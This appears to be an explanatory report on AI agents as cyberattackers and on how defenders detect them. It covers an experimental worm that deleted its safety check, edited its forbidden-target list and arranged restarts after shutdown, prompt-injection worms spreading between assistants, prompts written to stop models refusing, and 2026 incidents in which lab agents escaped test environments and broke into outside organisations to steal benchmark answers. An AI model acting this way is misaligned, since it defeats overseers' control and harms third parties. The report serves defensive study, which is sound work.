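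Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm broke into them in 41 of 67 attempts. It had access to a store of published security advisories, and for two of the flaws a single document with public attack instructions was enough. The agent applied what it read rather than discovering the flaws itself, but this is still a problem for defenders, because attackers were exploiting one of the three within ten hours of its disclosure. An organisation that takes two months to patch, as many did before WannaCry, would be exposed to each new flaw for most of that time.

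Earlier assessments rated small open-weight models too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues reply that the models lack knowledge more than judgement, and that the software around a model can supply that knowledge when needed. If they are right, testing the bare model will underestimate what an attacker can do with it. They also point to another group's system, built on large commercial models, that succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks after the software around the models was redesigned. That system did not copy itself, but its results suggest that the 44 per cent error rate is specific to a small model and does not apply to AI agents in general.

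### What the worm did when something blocked it

A directory called "sh" could stop the Morris worm, but the agent in the Toronto experiment often tried something else when it was blocked. On one machine, it could not download the software it needed because the machine did not trust a security certificate. Although its instructions did not cover certificates, the agent worked out the cause and switched to an unencrypted connection.

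It also removed safeguards the researchers had built in. One was a check meant to stop the worm from running outside the laboratory. A fault in the check made new copies quit on a few machines, and on several occasions the parent copy found the file responsible, deleted the check and tried again. At other times the agent edited a list of addresses it was forbidden to attack. The outer barriers held because they were part of the system that ran the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach them.

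A kill switch like WannaCry's would therefore be much less dependable against such a worm. WannaCry's copies could not remove their own check, but an agent that can read and rewrite its code may delete a check because it is in the way, even if the agent has no plan to escape control.

In two runs the agent, without being asked, arranged for a copy to restart if somebody shut it down. The researchers removed these arrangements when they appeared.

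In a run that the researchers left out of their results, they had accidentally packed a file of administrators' passwords with the worm, which used them to spread quickly. After 80 hours they shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and reinfected the network. Scripted worms can also return after an incomplete clean-up, as Livermore found in 1988 when it reconnected a half-repaired VAX. But this copy had kept what it learned during the first outbreak, and the way to make that useless was to change the passwords, since patching a flaw would not have done so.

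### What repeated attempts add

A worm that fails more than half the time can still take most of a network if it keeps trying. Suppose that each attempt on a machine has a 44 per cent chance of success and that three copies try in turn. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.44)³ = 1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82 per cent

This assumes that the attempts are independent, but in the experiment a failure often meant that the next attempt was more likely to fail too. One web server was compromised in all 15 attempts, and another in only one of 54. All the copies ran the same model and tended to get stuck on the same machines. Repeating the calculation with each machine's own success rate and averaging the results gives 74 per cent after three attempts. For the hardest machine, which had a success rate of 2.3 per cent, the chance after three attempts is only 7 per cent, and reaching 82 per cent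 would take about 75 attempts.

Some attempts failed because an earlier one had left the target broken, and others became easier because copies shared the passwords they had found.

The 44 per cent may also be a little high. The paper's results for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 per cent. The published rate presumably leaves out some attempts, such as those where the agent misjudged the weakness from the start. At 34 per cent, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 71 per cent of the time.

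The failures also matter to defenders. The list implies about 44 failed attempts per run, spread over a week on a network of 33 machines. Many would have left traces, such as error messages or refused logins, each giving defenders a chance to notice the intruder. In this experiment nobody was looking, and the researchers had installed no antivirus, intrusion detection or active firewall.

### Speed, and the number of possible victims

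The Slammer worm reached half its victims in under three minutes, while the adaptive worm took about five days to take over half of a 33-machine network.

The spread model helps explain the gap. K is the number of attempts per unit of time, multiplied by the share of targets with a usable weakness and the chance that an attack on such a target works. Slammer made thousands of attempts a second, but only one address in about 57,000 was vulnerable. When it found one, a single packet was enough to infect it. In the Toronto experiment every target was vulnerable and about a third of attempts worked, but all the copies together made only 66 attempts in a week, or one every two and a half hours. Attempts are slow because the agent has to call its language model hundreds of times for each target to explore the machine, plan and write code.

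Growth was also roughly linear at first, possibly because of the test's design. To run 15 trials at once, the researchers served them all from a shared bank of 30 GPUs, with about ten simultaneous requests per trial. New copies therefore added no computing power, much as copies of the first Code Red added no new addresses to scan. If every few copies had brought their own GPU, the worm might have sped up as it grew. It might also have started more slowly, since an attacker with a single GPU would have had less computing power than the shared bank provided. The five days are best read as a rough figure for one small model on particular hardware, and Guan and colleagues expect the time to shrink.

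If the figure is even roughly right, defenders who notice the worm have time to respond, which they did not have with Slammer. A single patch would help them less. One patch could have protected all 75,000 machines from Slammer. Guan and colleagues planted each named software flaw on only one machine, so patching any of them would have closed one route on one machine, and no vendor issues a patch for a reused password. Measures that don't depend on the particular weakness should work better. The researchers recommend limiting which machines can reach each other and checking every request for access, but they did not test either measure.

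### What the experiment leaves open

Real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-maintained ones, and an agent would spend much of its time on machines it can't break into. The experiment didn't test how well the worm finds the vulnerable ones. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the agent spent as long on each of the others, K would be a tenth as large.

The network was also flat, meaning that every machine could reach every other, which the researchers call a worst case. They gave the worm working low-level logins for at least two machines to see whether it could gain full control from there.

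The worm was not designed to hide, so it left regular traces such as unusual connections and the same passwords tried on machine after machine. An attacker who cared about secrecy would try to remove these traces. A small model could fail at this task too, so it is unknown how much its clumsiness would still give it away.

The claim that the worm sustains itself on stolen computing power rests on a separate, smaller test. In the main runs, the copies passed their requests back along the chain to the first machine, which forwarded them to the shared GPUs. Cutting off that machine would presumably have left all the copies without a model. In the smaller test, the researchers gave the agent full control of a machine with a GPU and asked it to set up the model there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 for installing an ordinary copy that used computing power from elsewhere.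 The team has therefore shown each part of the cycle, but has not run the full cycle across a network with the worm supplying its own computing power throughout.

### The two kinds of attacker compared

| | Scripted worm | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A list fixed before release | Chosen for each target, changed after failure |
| Speed | Slammer: most victims within ten minutes | Toronto worm: half of 33 machines in about five days |
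| Errors | The same in every copy | Frequent, but different from one attempt to the next |
| Computing power | Runs on whatever it infects; Slammer was 376 bytes of code | Needs a large GPU or a connection to one |
| Persuading people | One message for everybody | Can write to each person and answer replies |
| Purpose | Set by the author | A goal set by the operator; the agent picks the steps, sometimes unwanted ones |

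The agent's most obvious disadvantage is that it needs computing power. A printer or camera can pass on a copy of the worm but can't run its model, so it depends on a better-equipped machine elsewhere. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that between 15 and 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years, most of them large enough to run such a model. That total is a poor guide to how many a worm could reach, since many are presumably in the well-guarded data centres of big cloud companies. An operator who can pay for a commercial model, or steal access to one, avoids the problem but depends on a company that can cut off access.

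The evidence on persuasion is thin. Scripted malware has long relied partly on tricking people, as Nimda did when it arrived as an email attachment, but its author had to write the message in advance. A language model can fit the message to its reader and keep up a correspondence. The Toronto experiment didn't test this, because its simulated company had no employees to deceive. In TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots*, Dan Lohrmann of Presidio, a technology company, says that advanced bots already imitate people well enough that security teams spend hours checking false alarms. He was talking about automated traffic, though, which is very different from winning a person's trust.

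Experience with criminals may mislead most about purpose. The author of a scripted worm decides what it is for. WannaCry demanded money, and Code Red was written to attack the White House's web address. An agent can break into a company although nobody wanted it to, because the break-in is a step towards some other goal. The break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic happened this way, and TechTarget reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 similarly broke into a service run by another company. Diana Kelley of the security firm Noma Security told TechTarget that the people behind these tests were researchers and engineers who meant no harm.

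When an agent breaks into a system with no criminal directing it, there is no ransom note and no payment to trace. An organisation that thinks it has nothing worth stealing may still be at risk, because the agent need not be after money. Unlike the people behind WannaCry, though, the agent's developer usually wants it stopped as much as the victim does.

### Worms made of text

Another type of AI worm infects AI applications through the text they process. It uses prompt injection, which means placing text in an email, document or web page so that a model treats it as an instruction. This works because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

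In 2025 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated RAGworm, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. Guan and colleagues summarise it as a prompt that copies itself. Many assistants search a user's stored messages for relevant ones before replying, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search retrieves an infected message, the message's text can lead the assistant to copy that text into the email it sends. The recipient's assistant stores that email, and the process can repeat. Nassi, Bruce Schneier and Oleg Brodt have since proposed the name "promptware" for attacks in which an injected prompt goes through the stages of a malware attack, using the application's own tools and memory.

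In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) extended the idea from email assistants to agents that run for long periods and keep notes. They tested three open-source agent systems, which they do not name because the makers were still working on fixes. In the attack, an agent reads an attacker's message in a shared channel and copies part of it into a file, such as its list of scheduled tasks. The system later loads that file into the model's prompt automatically, and the model follows the planted text and posts a message that carries it to the next agent. The attacker does nothing after the first message, and no user has to click on anything.

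The paper's planted text passed through three steps between different agent systems without being adapted to each one. In some cases it moved from an agent with few permissions to one with more, because the second trusted messages from the first. The paper identifies 31 places across the three systems where planted text could persist and return to the model. The model was more likely to obey text loaded as if the user had typed it than text loaded as background instructions, but the paper rates compliance only as "high" or "lower" and gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attack is.

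These worms are written for language models, but they are more like Code Red than the Toronto worm. Someone writes the text in advance, and it relies on a single weakness, an assistant's tendency to act on what it reads. The victim's own model carries out the text's instructions. If a product's maker blocks untrusted text from returning to the prompt, the worm stops working on every copy of that product, as it would after a patch. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) likewise treats agent worms and adaptive computer worms as separate lines of research.

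The defence that Zha and Wang propose is close to a patch in this sense. It stops an agent from saving outside text and later loading it as trusted material, and it withholds risky powers from an agent that has just read something from outside. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. The same team designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent attacker would be a harder test.

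A worm that spreads between AI assistants differs from older worms because the assistants summarise and reword what they pass on. Its text may therefore change at each step, and a signature written for the original may not match later versions. Rewording can also destroy the worm, so Zha and Wang had to look for text that would survive it. Part of the weakness such worms exploit is in how language models process text, and no single software update has removed it.

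As with scripted malware, a worm that spreads between AI agents keeps going if each infection causes more than one new infection on average. Matsuoka works through a complication, which is that the worm can spread between different kinds of agent. Suppose that an infected email assistant infects 0.6 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents on average, and that an infected coding agent infects 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. Neither group could sustain the worm alone, but together each infection causes 1.1 new ones. In Matsuoka's own example, which also uses invented numbers, the combined figure is 1.092, and it falls to 0.381 once the operators isolate the agents from outside contacts and restrict what they can store. A company could therefore test each of its AI products separately, find them all safe, and still have a network in which such a worm spreads.

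## How defenders detect hostile activity

The Toronto worm failed about 44 times in each run, on a network where the researchers had installed no detection software. On a real network, the chance of noticing such failures depends on methods that defenders have developed over four decades. The earliest was the signature. Symantec's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Both Offensive and Defensive Capabilities* (2025) lists what the company added afterwards, starting with a heuristic system called Bloodhound, followed by behavioural analysis, reputation scores and cloud analysis. Much of the industry followed a similar path.

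### Signatures

A signature scanner compares a file or a stretch of network traffic with patterns from known malware. A match identifies the malware, and usually a way to remove it is already known. The method is quick and seldom wrong, and it would have worked well against the Morris worm, whose main program spread in two fixed versions.

Defenders can write a signature for a piece of malware only after someone has caught it, so signatures don't protect the first victims. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson adds that a more general signature matches more variants of an attack but also more harmless activity, and that once a company sells its signatures, attackers can study them and vary their methods. He also discusses a test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, using simulated traffic modelled partly on a US Air Force base. The detection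 rates of signature-based detectors fell sharply for new attacks.

### Heuristics against malware that rewrites itself

A polymorphic virus randomly changes its code each time it copies itself, but every copy does the same thing. Typically, it encrypts its main part with a new key for each copy and includes a short decryption routine, which also changes. A scanner looking for a fixed pattern may therefore find nothing that two copies have in common.

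Antivirus makers responded with heuristics, rules of thumb that score a file for suspicious features, such as instructions that modify other programs. Some scanners also run the file briefly in a simulated computer. A scrambled virus has to unscramble itself to work, and the scanner can then search for the part that stays the same from copy to copy.

A heuristic scanner examines the same file as a signature scanner but gives only a degree of suspicion. It raises false alarms because harmless software, such as installers and copy protection, does some of the same odd things as malware. Running the file in a simulation to find a part that stays constant across copies also fails if each copy is a different program underneath.

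### Behavioural detection

Behavioural detection examines records of what programs and accounts do, such as the files they open, the commands they run and the machines they contact, and raises an alarm describing any suspicious act. Rewriting the code does little to evade it if the new code still has to do the same things.

The simpler kind of behavioural detection uses rules written in advance. The security company Elastic, for example, sells rules that raise an alarm when a program meant only to process data starts a command line or a download. Such rules miss hostile behaviour that their writers did not anticipate.

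The other kind, anomaly detection, learns what is normal for a user or program and reports departures from it. Axelsson describes a 1999 study by Warrender and colleagues, who recorded the requests that nine UNIX programs made to the operating system. They trained six kinds of detector on part of the normal record, counted false alarms on the rest, and then inserted intrusions to see how many the detectors caught.

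An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless new behaviour, such as a new employee's habits. Over time, a patient attacker may get the detector to classify their activity as normal. Both kinds of behavioural detection struggle to identify an intruder who logs in with a real user's password and does what that user might do.

### Why most alarms are false

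Axelsson imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write a million log records a day. Somebody tries to break in twice a day, and each attempt affects about ten records, so 20 of the million are hostile. Suppose that a detector raises an alarm for 99 per cent of hostile records and for only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

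True alarms: 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are real: 20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2 per cent

A detector that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless records can still be wrong in 98 per cent of its alarms if harmless records outnumber hostile ones by about 50,000 to one. The proportion of hostile records is called the base rate, and failing to account for it is the base-rate fallacy.

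Catching the last 1 per cent of hostile records would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records would leave about ten a day, and two-thirds of all alarms would be real. Axelsson thought a useful system needed roughly that rate. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

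When he compared published tests with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close to meeting it, including one of Warrender's. Those systems are about 25 years old, but Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still found enough false alarms to argue that researchers should study false alarms as closely as true ones.

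The table applies the same calculation to other situations. The figures in its third and fourth rows are invented to show the size of the effect.

| Situation, with a million records a day | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hostile records, 99% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The same, with false alarms cut to 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 66% |
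| Intruder uses valid credentials, so the detector catches only half | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A tenth of records come from the firm's own AI agents, and 5% of those set off an alarm | 20 | 5,900 | 0.3% |
| A noisy agent produces 3,520 hostile records a day | 3,485 | 1,000 | 78% |

An intruder who uses valid credentials and ordinary tools leaves records that look harmless. The thieves CERT-In described in October 2026, for instance, used a lender's own keys from its own servers. The defender can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then flag more employees doing their jobs. If restoring a 99 per cent detection rate raised the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, the site would get 10,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 500 would be real.

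Legitimate AI agents cause the opposite problem, because their harmless activity can look hostile. A company's coding agent may run many commands quickly, read configuration files that contain passwords, and retry when something fails. *Security After Signatures* (Jones, 2026), a post for the security company Darktrace, reports that automation and agent-like software carry out a growing share of business activity. A company could exempt its approved agents from the rules, but Elastic advises against exempting a whole tool. The exemption would still apply if an approved agent strayed from its task or an attacker took it over.

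The last row favours the defender. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the roughly five-day break-in of July 2026, or about 3,520 a day. An intruder that active at Axelsson's small site would raise the base rate enough to make most alarms real. This calculation assumes that each action looks as suspicious as an ordinary intrusion, and Hugging Face's logs are surely far larger than a million records a day. Still, an agent that takes thousands of actions is easier to notice than a person who makes ten careful moves.

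### Correlation of weak signals

Correlation software groups events that involve the same machine, account or period but are too weak on their own to justify an alarm. It produces fewer cases than there were events, each with several pieces of evidence.

The base-rate calculation explains why this works. Before any alarm, the odds that a record is hostile are about 1 to 50,000. The detector in the example flags 99 per cent of hostile records and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 99/0.1 = 990. That brings them to about 1 to 50, the 2 per cent found above. A second, independent detector of the same quality multiplies them by 990 again:

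990 × 990 / 50,000 ≈ 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent

Much weaker clues can also add up to strong evidence. Five independent clues, each ten times as common in hostile activity as in harmless activity, multiply the odds that the activity is hostile by 100,000, raising them from 1:50,000 to 2:1.

Darktrace's *From Click to Command* describes a case in which malware on Apple computers used the system's own scripting language. Infected machines repeatedly sent messages to addresses that few others contacted, using unusual connection settings. Darktrace, which sells software that correlates such signals, says each was weak on its own but together they showed an intruder establishing control.

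A detector is useless if defenders ignore all its signals, but acting on every one is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a 2008 paper on the economics of the problem, therefore studies rules for waiting before responding. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive but also gives the intruder more time.

The calculation fails if the clues are not independent. A harmless but unusual program can set off five rules at once for the same reason, and those alarms are little more evidence of hostile activity than one would be. Correlating alarms also works less well when an intruder's actions are scattered over many machines, as they were at Hugging Face.

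Companies now use language models to help group related alerts. Elastic replayed the Hugging Face intrusion through its own product, using public reports and mock data, and says the model assembled the scattered alerts into a single chain of attack. This was an easy test because Elastic already knew what there was to find.

A language model that reads logs can also be misled by text planted in them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes FRUITSHELL, malware that criminals or spies have used in real operations. It contains text meant to get past security systems that rely on language models. Worms made of text exploit the same weakness.

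### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy machine that has no legitimate use. Since nobody has a reason to visit it, most visits are suspicious, so it avoids the base rate problem that other detectors have. It also records what visitors do, which shows the defender their methods. The Army laboratory's bait machine of 1988 was a honeypot in this sense. The survey *SoK* (2025) cites two 2004 works that developed the idea, one on detecting worms with honeypots on a local network and the other on virtual honeypots.

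A honeypot can miss an attack on the machine next to it, and a visitor that recognises the decoy can leave. Some visitors are harmless. In August 2026 OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reposted a report from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer monitoring group, about a honeypot that imitated a language model service. Someone had listed the honeypot as a "free" model, and a real coding agent sent it session data, including file contents and a record of earlier work.

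In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, adapted decoy servers to look for AI agents. They hid instructions in the text that a visitor would see after breaking in, which a language model may obey but a script would ignore. They also timed the replies, because they expected a person to take longer than a model to read and type. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, their plain-language account, adds that they listed the servers on search engines popular with hackers.

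In about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight may have come from AI agents. That base rate, about one in a million, is even lower than at Axelsson's site. A test that mistook one ordinary attempt in 100,000 for an agent would have produced 81 false alarms, about ten times the number of candidates. It was therefore sensible to combine two tests and to call the eight "potential" agents. The trial ended in January 2025, so it is a poor guide to how common such agents are now. The count on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page had passed 16.6 million interactions by June 2026.

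Other teams have built decoys that interfere with attacking agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, traces the idea to late 2024, when Pasquini and colleagues used planted instructions to make an agent sabotage itself. Later decoys add fake files and services, chosen based on what the agent has already done, to keep it away from the real target.

Language models can also run decoys. *Honeyval* (2026) tested imitation web servers against several hacking agents. Some servers followed fixed rules, and others used a model to write their replies. The model-run servers kept most agents busy for longer than the rule-based ones, largely fooled them, and in most pairings cost less to run than the agent did.

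The advantage may not last. *Say Shibboleth* cites a hacking agent that correctly identified publicly available honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19 per cent when they did not.

### Malware that queries a model

In November 2025 Google reported malware that calls a language model while it runs. One example, which Google first saw in June 2025, was PROMPTFLUX, a program that installs other malware. Its author designed it to request new versions of its code from Google's Gemini model so that antivirus software would miss it. One variant was meant to do this every hour.

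PROMPTFLUX is a polymorphic virus that uses a language model to rewrite its code, so a signature for one version might miss the next. But each new version had to keep the hidden payload, the Gemini access key and the instructions for the next rewrite. It also had to install itself to run at startup and keep calling the model, and behavioural rules can look for both. The samples were unfinished, with one self-rewriting function switched off. Google judged that they could not compromise a device and shut down the accounts involved.

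APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a model in live operations. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's online service, to write Windows commands that would gather system information and copy the user's documents. It then ran whatever the model returned and sent the results to the attackers' server.

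A scanner that read the PROMPTSTEAL file would not have found those commands, because the model wrote them only when the program ran. At that point, behavioural detection could catch a supposed image generator copying documents. This method copes with polymorphic viruses, so it also has a chance against such malware. Neither program was an adaptive agent, since each program's author fixed the requests to the model in advance and the model only wrote the code.

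Attackers who depend on an outside model also reveal their activity to the company that runs it. Iranian state hackers asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of their command-and-control server and its encryption key, and Google says this helped it disrupt their campaign. The victim sees much less. Elastic suggests using connections to well-known model services as background for an investigation, because developers' machines make the same connections all day.

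### The visit from "Skynet"

In the summer of 2026 Symantec ran a honeypot that imitated an AI model left open to the internet. Criminals look for such models to hijack, a practice called LLMjacking, so that the owner pays for their use and they avoid a ban from the provider. A post by the security company Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. It also describes an attacker who used an exposed model in June 2026 to direct an automated hacking tool.

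Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Symantec caught. An attack tool connected to the decoy, treated it as a working model and sent it everything a model would need to run the attack. The request described about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, breaking into common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, in a mode the operators called "Skynet". They had also added text to stop a commercial model from refusing, for example by describing the reading of secret keys as ordinary programming work.

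A day later, the honeypot received a request from a different address, asking it to decode a string. The string was a script that would install a cryptocurrency miner, apparently written for servers that handle camera video. The honeypot ran neither the tools nor the script.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec published its findings on 21 October 2026. By then, the honeypot had received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most visitors were looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files, so the total does not measure the size of the Skynet operation. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* presents the tool as a running campaign but notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers or victims there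 were. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, the researchers had no evidence that the tool had been used in large-scale attacks.

The decoy worked because an agent that borrows a stranger's model has to send its instructions to that stranger. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an earlier case, in March, when someone sent an exposed model server a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions of Strix, a well-known automated hacking agent. Honeypots can keep catching such agents as long as criminals look for free models, but they would reveal much less about an operator with their own computing power.

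A company that Skynet attacked would see scans, break-in attempts and a mining program, but none of this text. Symantec's researchers said that no single technique was new, so existing detection rules for those techniques should still apply.

### What marks an agent

Knowing whether an attacker is an agent, a person or a script matters mainly for choosing a response. The clearest sign of an agent rather than a script is quick recovery from failure. Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER* describes an extortion attack on a company's database that Sysdig attributed to an agent working without a person. The attacker created a hidden administrator account, failed to log in, tested two explanations in parallel, rewrote its code and logged in within 31 seconds. A fixed script would have repeated the failed step, and a person would probably have needed longer.

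The attack code also contained comments in plain English explaining why each target was worth attacking. Michael Clark of Sysdig, quoted on Slashdot, called the code "self-narrating". Comments like these are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a criminal who uses an AI coding assistant would leave similar ones.

Hugging Face's responders noticed different signs, which Elastic lists. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed expert moves with malformed commands, produced large amounts of invented or incoherent input, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches also contained the names of the benchmark they were trying to solve, which revealed their goal.

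Smaller cases fit the pattern. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* describes one researcher's decoy, which received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a visitor that switched between tools, worked in bursts and changed its plan partway through. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that another agent accidentally made its own files public online.

How long a sign of an AI agent lasts depends on its cause. Malformed commands and invented facts are model mistakes, which better models make less often. Plain-text comments and exposed files come from carelessness, which operators can correct. Strix's instructions, for example, already forbade the agent to put its name in its traffic. According to *Say Shibboleth*, agents are also becoming less likely to obey planted text, because developers train their models to resist it. Speed may last longer as a sign,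 since it is much of the reason for using an agent.

Elastic recommends using these marks to sort alarms, not to block anyone automatically. It prefers to rely on actions that most intruders, human or automated, have to take, such as collecting passwords, using them, or sending data to an unusual destination. A more capable model still has to do most of these, although an intruder with valid credentials will do them in ways that look normal.

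Cisco Talos researchers expect that criminals will eventually place agents with their own models inside victims' networks, where the agents will work slowly and use the system's ordinary tools. Such an agent would combine the cases that detectors handle worst. It would not contact a honeypot posing as a free model, because it has its own, and it would produce few of the failed attempts that might have exposed the Toronto worm.

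## Which organisations noticed the AI agents that reached them in 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strayed from their assigned tasks and reached outside organisations. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, caught its intruders within days. Most of the other victims whose experience is public learned of the break-in from the company responsible, often months later, even though an intruder that takes thousands of actions a day should be easier to notice than a careful one.

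The delay in the table runs from the agent's arrival to the day the organisation learned of it, unless the entry gives another end point.

| Organisation reached | When | Who found out, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by linking weak signals | About four to six days |
| OpenAI's own package server | From 26 May | OpenAI, after an outage on 4 July and again on 19 July | 39 days to the outage, 54 to the wider attack |
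| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | Earliest in April | Anthropic, by searching old test records in July | Up to about four months |
| Third parties entered by an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | At least six months |
| PyPI, a public software library | Between April and July | PyPI's own security systems | About an hour |
| Three companies entered by Google's Gemini | Reportedly May | Unknown; the press reported it in September | About four months until it was public |
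| An Australian government health portal | Reportedly 18 June | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| An open-source software project | By 28 July | The maintainer rejected the agent's code; the testers separately saw odd data transfers | Unknown |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September; the police heard on 7 October | 81 days |
| Indian organisations | Dates unpublished | AI companies, through internal reviews | Unknown |

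### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to stay inside a closed environment. Hugging Face's investigators believe the intruder guessed that Hugging Face might store the exercises' solutions and broke in to copy them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of their forensic report, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (UTC).

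The agents escaped OpenAI's environment by exploiting a zero-day (a flaw still unknown to the software's maker) in a server that supplied software packages to the test machines. They then took over a code-testing service that another company's customer had left exposed, and used it as their base.

Hugging Face runs programs that read the datasets its users upload. The agents used a dataset that pointed to files on Hugging Face's own machine, and the program that read it returned their contents, including access keys. They also hid code in a dataset's settings, and the program ran it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. It reports that the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

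The agents were busiest at the weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 1,135 actions for Friday 10 July, when they were mostly exploring, and 7,677 for Saturday, when they spread through the clusters. They sent results out through Hugging Face's public interface and stored them in datasets they could read from outside. Some of that traffic would have looked like ordinary use of the site.

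Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. The system flagged the break-in by correlating several signals, the method described in the previous section. The company dated the discovery only to "earlier this week", which puts it about four to six days after the first recorded action. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

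By 16 July Hugging Face had recognised that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, but it did not know whose it was. The evidence was thousands of actions from many short-lived machines, and command and control that kept moving between public services. Hugging Face thought the model might be a commercial one whose restrictions somebody had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intrusion actually came from a laboratory's tests of its own unreleased models.

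METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Early press accounts had described one agent working over a weekend, but Breached.company (2026) notes that the final investigations corrected both points.

Hugging Face also used language models to work out what the intruders had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the agents' encrypted commands, and Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an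 interest in this conclusion, but any victim that relies on a commercial model could meet the same refusal.

While ejecting the intruders, the investigators also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside service the agents had used as a base. Most victims would not have this evidence.

The agents read some operational records of search queries and five datasets that appeared to relate to the exercises. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset. Detection only partly explains the limited damage, because the agents became administrators in 13 hours and Hugging Face took days to find them. An intruder with the same access and a wider goal could have done far more damage before anyone noticed.

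### OpenAI finds out from its victim

OpenAI had warnings for two months before it understood them. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task attacked Artifactory, the package server. The attack failed, but the agent found that it could write files there. A few days later another agent, which lacked a file it needed, left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and began to reply. On 26 May they used the server to reach the internet indirectly, and on 26 June they used a zero-day to run commands on it.

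On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and caused an outage. The Morris worm was also noticed because it overloaded computers. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages, repaired the flaw and reported it to the server's maker. By 8 July the agents were leaving messages in directory names instead. They then broke into the server again through a new flaw and gained administrator access to a cluster inside OpenAI. The company had recognised a fault in one server on 4 July, but the agents kept looking for others after the repair.

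When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected too. Three days later, OpenAI staff identified the attack on their own server and began to trace the agents' movements. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials, which they had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

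Schneier compares the case with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the laboratory, and asks why OpenAI faces no criminal charges. Morris saw within hours that his program was out of control, whereas OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the attack to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and needed Hugging Face's help to find out.

### Anthropic searches its own records

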